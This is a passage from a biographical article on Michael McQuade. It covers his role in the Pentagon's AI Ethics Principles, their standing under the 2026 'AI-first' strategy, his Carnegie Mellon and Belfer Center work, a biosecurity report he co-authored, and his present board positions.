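McQuade and the board also appealed to the military's record. He spoke of its "enormous history and capacity and culture" of doing complex, dangerous things, and the report cited more than five decades of operating nuclear-powered warships without a harmful reactor accident. That record is impressive, but the comparison with AI is loose because naval reactors are well understood and run by specialists, while the board itself warned that AI systems would fail in surprising ways.

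Military leaders also worried about falling behind. Shanahan did not want a future in which adversaries had "a fully AI-enabled force" and the United States did not. The board replied that it did not intend to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities, and argued that considering ethics from the start makes weapons more effective. That is sometimes true, but testing and documentation take time. The board's proposal to sort uses by risk was a better answer, because it would have confined most of the delay to systems where a mistake could be serious.

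Some outside analysts cared more about follow-through than wording. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, wrote in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) that "the real challenge of adoption and implementation is just beginning." Shanahan made a start by hiring an AI ethicist, and in 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo on putting the principles into practice, followed by a detailed plan. Officials began to call the effort "responsible AI," which Roff later described as shorthand for meeting the five principles and doing the testing they required. In 2023 the Pentagon added the principles to its revised autonomous weapons directive.

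### The end of McQuade's board service

By then McQuade had left the board, probably in September 2020, when some members' terms ended. He had joined in July 2016, so that date would fit a four-year term. If he stayed longer, it was only until early 2021, when the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a review of the Pentagon's advisory boards and dismissed the members his predecessors had appointed, including those on the Defense Innovation Board. Either way, McQuade's departure does not seem to reflect on his work.

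### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. In the six-page memo, Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo does not mention the AI Ethics Principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) called them "conspicuously absent."

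The memo has a section on "responsible AI," subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." In it, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers cannot prohibit uses that the law allows.

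Two less prominent orders may matter more for the principles. Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. Esper adopted the principles on his own authority rather than under a statute, so in theory the board could waive them to speed up a project.

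That same month the Pentagon merged the Defense Innovation Board, which had proposed the principles, into a new advisory board, so the original board can no longer press for them as a separate body.

The memo omits the principles but does not rescind them. In March 2026, a Department of the Air Force web page still listed the 2021 memo on responsible AI and the plan to carry it out. The Pentagon's website now files the 2020 announcement in a "historical collection," but this looks like routine archiving, because the 2019 news story about the board has the same label.

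When a WBUR interviewer suggested in March that the principles were no longer active, Roff found it hard to answer. She described continuing discussion of responsible AI inside the Pentagon, alongside pressure to move faster. She thought the word "equitable" had become politically charged, although the principle was about unintended mathematical bias, such as a personnel tool that skews pay in a way nobody chose. She also still cited the autonomous weapons directive as current policy. As of that month, the principles were probably still formally in force, but they had little visible support from the secretary, and an order not yet carried out could change or override them.

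The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic may have made the principles' standing look worse than it was. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had taken part in the board's consultations seven years earlier. But the five principles contain neither of the prohibitions he wanted, so the Pentagon could have followed all of them and still had this dispute. The dispute is better evidence of how Hegseth applied "any lawful use", since he would not let a supplier set limits beyond those in the law.

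## Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and present roles, 2019 to 2026

McQuade started as Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research in January 2019, while still advising the Pentagon on software and AI. He gave up his seat as a trustee to take the job and reported to the university's president, Farnam Jahanian. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2018), he would oversee the offices that handle research grants and contracts, ethics and compliance, research systems, and the transfer of inventions to companies. Jahanian wrote that the university had decided to "re-create" the position, so McQuade was probably not the first to hold it. His immediate predecessor, Gary Fedder, had run research as a vice provost.

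McQuade retired from the post at the end of June 2021. In a letter that Carnegie Mellon University published that May, Jahanian credited him with "significant growth in our sponsored research expenditures," or spending on research that outside funders pay for, but gave no figures. Funding was already growing when McQuade arrived, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed. Spending on company-sponsored research rose 18 percent from fiscal 2015 to fiscal 2018, and awards for large research centers rose from $77 million in fiscal 2015 to $104 million in fiscal 2017.

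His clearest achievement there was leading the effort to set up a Covid testing laboratory, which took less than four months. The laboratory opened in January 2021 and had completed more than 60,000 tests by early May, or roughly 500 a day. Jahanian called it instrumental in letting the university hold more activities in person.

### Defense research at Carnegie Mellon

McQuade spent much of his time working with the Pentagon. Gerson reported that by September 2019 he had increased the university's contact with government agencies, especially the Department of Defense. Earlier that year, the US Army had opened a hub for its AI Task Force at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, with other universities and companies as partners. The Army wanted technology to modernize how it equips and protects soldiers. McQuade felt "very good" about the university's role, though the Army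 had probably chosen the site before he started.

McQuade told Gerson that it was extremely important to have people at the forefront of AI science and also people "at the cutting-edge of the ethics, societal impact and psychology of AI." He thought Carnegie Mellon was well placed for this because its departments worked closely together. Five weeks later he introduced the AI Ethics Principles at the Defense Innovation Board's meeting, so he was making a similar case to both the university and the Pentagon. The idea is sensible because an ethicist who does not know how a system fails will struggle to write a useful rule for it, and its engineers may not notice whom it harms. But McQuade was praising his employer in its own newsletter, and he did not explain what should happen when the two groups disagree.

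More than half of Carnegie Mellon's research funding comes from federal agencies, according to the university's *Frequently Asked Questions*. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet, counted more than $2.8 billion in Pentagon awards to the university since fiscal 2008. Among highly selective private research universities, only MIT (about $18 billion) and Johns Hopkins (about $15.5 billion) received more. Some students have protested that the money makes the university complicit in war.

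The largest tie is probably the Software Engineering Institute, whose staff had helped with the SWAP study. Jahanian credited McQuade with promoting closer collaboration between the campus and the institute. In July 2020, halfway through McQuade's term, the Pentagon extended the university's contract to run the institute for five years at a value of up to $2.7 billion, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Cyber research and development contract with Carnegie Mellon extended by DoD* (2020). The Pentagon renewed the contract again in June 2025, Jahanian announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Secures 5-year Contract Renewal* (2025). The new maximum is $1.5 billion for work through June 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D*.

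These sums are upper limits, and actual spending can be much lower. The Air Force, which awarded the 2025 contract, allocated only $416,000 when it announced the deal. Even so, a $2.7 billion limit for five years is hard to reconcile with PublicSource's total of $2.8 billion since 2008. Either the institute spent far less than its limit or PublicSource left out some of the institute's money.

McQuade's new job therefore gave him a new conflict of interest. For at least twenty months he sat on the Defense Innovation Board while running research at a university that relied on Pentagon money. This could have affected even his general advice, because a research chief who needs the Pentagon's goodwill has a reason not to advise it against building something. But there is little reason to think the money shaped the AI Ethics Principles or the SWAP study. The principles ban nothing, but members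 with quite different employers also voted for them. The SWAP study, which McQuade finished after moving to the university, bluntly described the Pentagon's failures.

In December 2020 McQuade joined the board of directors of Albany International, which makes fabrics for paper machines and woven composite parts for aircraft, engines and missiles. The company described him in its announcement as still serving on the Defense Innovation Board. If that was accurate, he stayed on the Defense Innovation Board until Austin dismissed its members in early 2021, rather than leaving in September 2020. He would have advised the Pentagon for a month or two while also a director of a defense supplier.

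### Advisory work after 2021

After retiring as vice president, McQuade became special adviser to Jahanian. He still held that title in May 2024, when the trustees elected him back to the board, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Board of Trustees Elects New Members* (2024). He advised on the university's research and argued for national investment in science and technology.

McQuade's role in the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA) is unclear. The network brought together researchers studying how the government could decide which technologies matter most to the country. Its directory entry, *Michael McQuade*, describes his career and gives his Carnegie Mellon title but not what he did in the network.

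McQuade was also a member of the National Academies' National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable, according to his Belfer Center biography. There, universities, companies and security agencies discussed how to protect research from foreign theft and interference without cutting off useful exchange. He had already worked on this problem at Carnegie Mellon. Jahanian praised him for defending universities' role in a global research community while balancing "the necessary protections of intellectual property and security."

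### The Belfer Center program

In September 2024 McQuade became the first director of the Belfer Center's Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy. Ash Carter, the defense secretary who had put him on the Defense Innovation Board, led the center from 2017 until 2022. At the launch, Carter's widow, Stephanie, said the program would continue the work of his last years. According to Mao and Patel, in *Harvard Kennedy School Belfer Center Launches New Program On Technology*, the program was also the first major step by Jeremy Weinstein, the Harvard Kennedy School's new dean, to expand the school's work on technology.

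McQuade's goals for the program were to contribute to policy debates and to train people who understand both technology and government. Belfer Center (2024) listed the program's subjects as competition with China, international rules for AI and bioengineering, the geopolitics of clean energy, and scientific cooperation between rivals.

Much of its early work consisted of fellowships and grants. Six early-career fellows arrived in the first year to study topics such as the responsible use of AI and US-China competition in space. According to the Belfer Center's *Highlights of the 2024-2025 Achievements of the ETSAGP Program*, fellows also organized three student groups on AI, and the program started Move37, a project to develop AI tools for negotiation and diplomacy. A second group began in the autumn of 2025, and their topics included technological surprise from China and the geopolitical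 effects of small AI systems.

The program also funds Harvard faculty, together with the university's engineering school. The first three grants, each for two years, went to work on AI in democracy movements, AI trade policy and the strain that data centers put on electricity grids. Belfer Center's *2026 Faculty Award Winners* describes three more:

- Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist, is studying AI that adds new issues to a negotiation and links them, so that the parties have more possible deals to choose from.
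- Wolfram Schlenker, who studies the global food system, is building a model to forecast food crises from satellite, weather and soil data. He will test it against the forecasts that experts at a US-funded famine warning network made from 2009 to 2020.
- Juncheng Yang, an engineering professor, is comparing US and Chinese AI models and surveying practitioners in poorer countries about why they choose one over another. He will also measure how hard it is to switch later.

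In April 2026 the program announced the Nova Fellows, a scheme for senior scientists and engineers from private companies. McQuade hoped the fellows would share what they knew about how companies develop and deploy technology, and learn how governments make policy. Under the terms in the Belfer Center's *Nova Fellowship*, fellows work part-time for three to ten months, spend at least 30 percent of that time in Cambridge, and produce something useful for policy, such as a paper or workshop. The center was still recruiting its first class in June 2026.

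The fellowship offers a workstation, research help and perhaps some travel money, but lists no salary, so many fellows will probably stay on a company's payroll while they write about policies that affect it. Harvard's conflict-of-interest rules apply to them, and McQuade has more experience with such conflicts than most. The conflicts are still a real risk for a program that wants governments to trust its advice.

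### McQuade on AI and China

McQuade gives the fullest public account of his views in the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Michael McQuade*, an undated interview from around the program's launch. He seems to have published no opinion articles and given no congressional testimony on AI or China in 2025 or 2026, so some of those views may be out of date.

McQuade's main worry about AI was testing. He said it would be "great" to make every large language model pass a minimum set of safety standards. People can judge a model's answer to a question, but he doubted that anyone could yet say with confidence how the model had reached it. Test and evaluation methods, he said, were "not moving fast enough." He wanted developers to build in new ways to verify their systems, and he asked how governments should make rules for systems that "evolve in the wild, and not in the lab." The Defense Innovation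 Board had raised much the same problem in 2019 about military AI that keeps learning after it is tested.

McQuade argued for acting soon because technology was moving faster than the institutions that make policy for it. Without more expertise in government, he thought, it would only get faster "in an unmanaged way." He mentioned deepfakes and election interference as social harms, but he also wanted to support innovation in technologies with "such vast potential." He did not propose a particular law or regulator.

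McQuade said little about China by name. He described a "multi-polar world" in which the United States was no longer the only scientific leader and other countries often had very different motivations, so he concluded that governments and researchers needed to set up ways of talking to one another. This view is milder than much of the rhetoric about China in Washington, and it fits his earlier defense of international research at Carnegie Mellon.

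### Biological risk and loss of control

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is probably the program's most substantial publication. It is a long report on how AI and biotechnology together could make biological attacks easier. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the project. McQuade is the second of fifteen contributing authors, and she called him her "essential collaborator." She credited other colleagues, but not McQuade, with particular parts of the text, so the recommendations are better evidence of what he was willing to endorse than of which ideas were his.

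Countries have traditionally deterred attacks by denying an enemy the means to succeed or by threatening to punish it afterward. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that neither is enough against biological weapons, because AI and cheaper DNA synthesis put the means within reach of more people, and a victim may not know whom to punish. They propose detecting outbreaks early, treating people quickly and recovering fast, so that attackers expect to gain little and have less reason to try.

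This should work best on governments and others who weigh gains against losses. It is less convincing for a small group that wants to kill people and accepts a poor chance of success. Resilience would still save lives then, and would also help against natural epidemics, so the policy does not depend entirely on deterrence.

The paper also recommends federal rules to prevent attacks. They would cover AI models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test models for biological risks before release, monitor misuse afterward and report incidents. Companies with independent audits and strong safeguards could receive tax credits or some protection from liability. Firms that make DNA would have to screen their customers and the sequences they order. These recommendations are much more specific than anything McQuade proposed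 in the interview.

The report recommends a structured dialogue with China on AI-enabled biotechnology, similar to past talks on nuclear terrorism, and an industrial policy to reduce US dependence on Chinese drug ingredients and manufacturing. These aims could conflict, since China may be less willing to share information about dangers with a country that is trying to replace Chinese suppliers.

McQuade has put his name to strong warnings about catastrophe. The report describes the biological risks as "potentially existential," and at the 2024 launch he spoke of "managing extreme risks" from AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. But the report's case for urgency rests on people misusing AI. McQuade does not appear to have publicly discussed loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. He came closest in 2019, when he said the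 Pentagon needed a way to detect AI systems doing things it had not intended.

### Present roles

As of early December 2026, McQuade's known positions were:

- Since December 2020, director of Albany International. According to Albany International's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he chairs the compensation committee and sits on the governance committee. Shareholders re-elected him on May 15, 2026, with about 95 percent of the votes cast.
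- Since July 1, 2024, voting trustee of Carnegie Mellon, his second period on its board. He is on the 2026–27 list in Carnegie Mellon University's *Voting Trustees*. Trustees normally serve five years, so his term should run until June 2029.
- Since September 2024, director of the Belfer Center program. The center's August 2026 report gives him that title, as does Carnegie Mellon's current list of trustees.
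- By March 2026, board member of Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce the threat of nuclear weapons. Ploughshares' *Board & Advisors* names him but does not give the date he joined.
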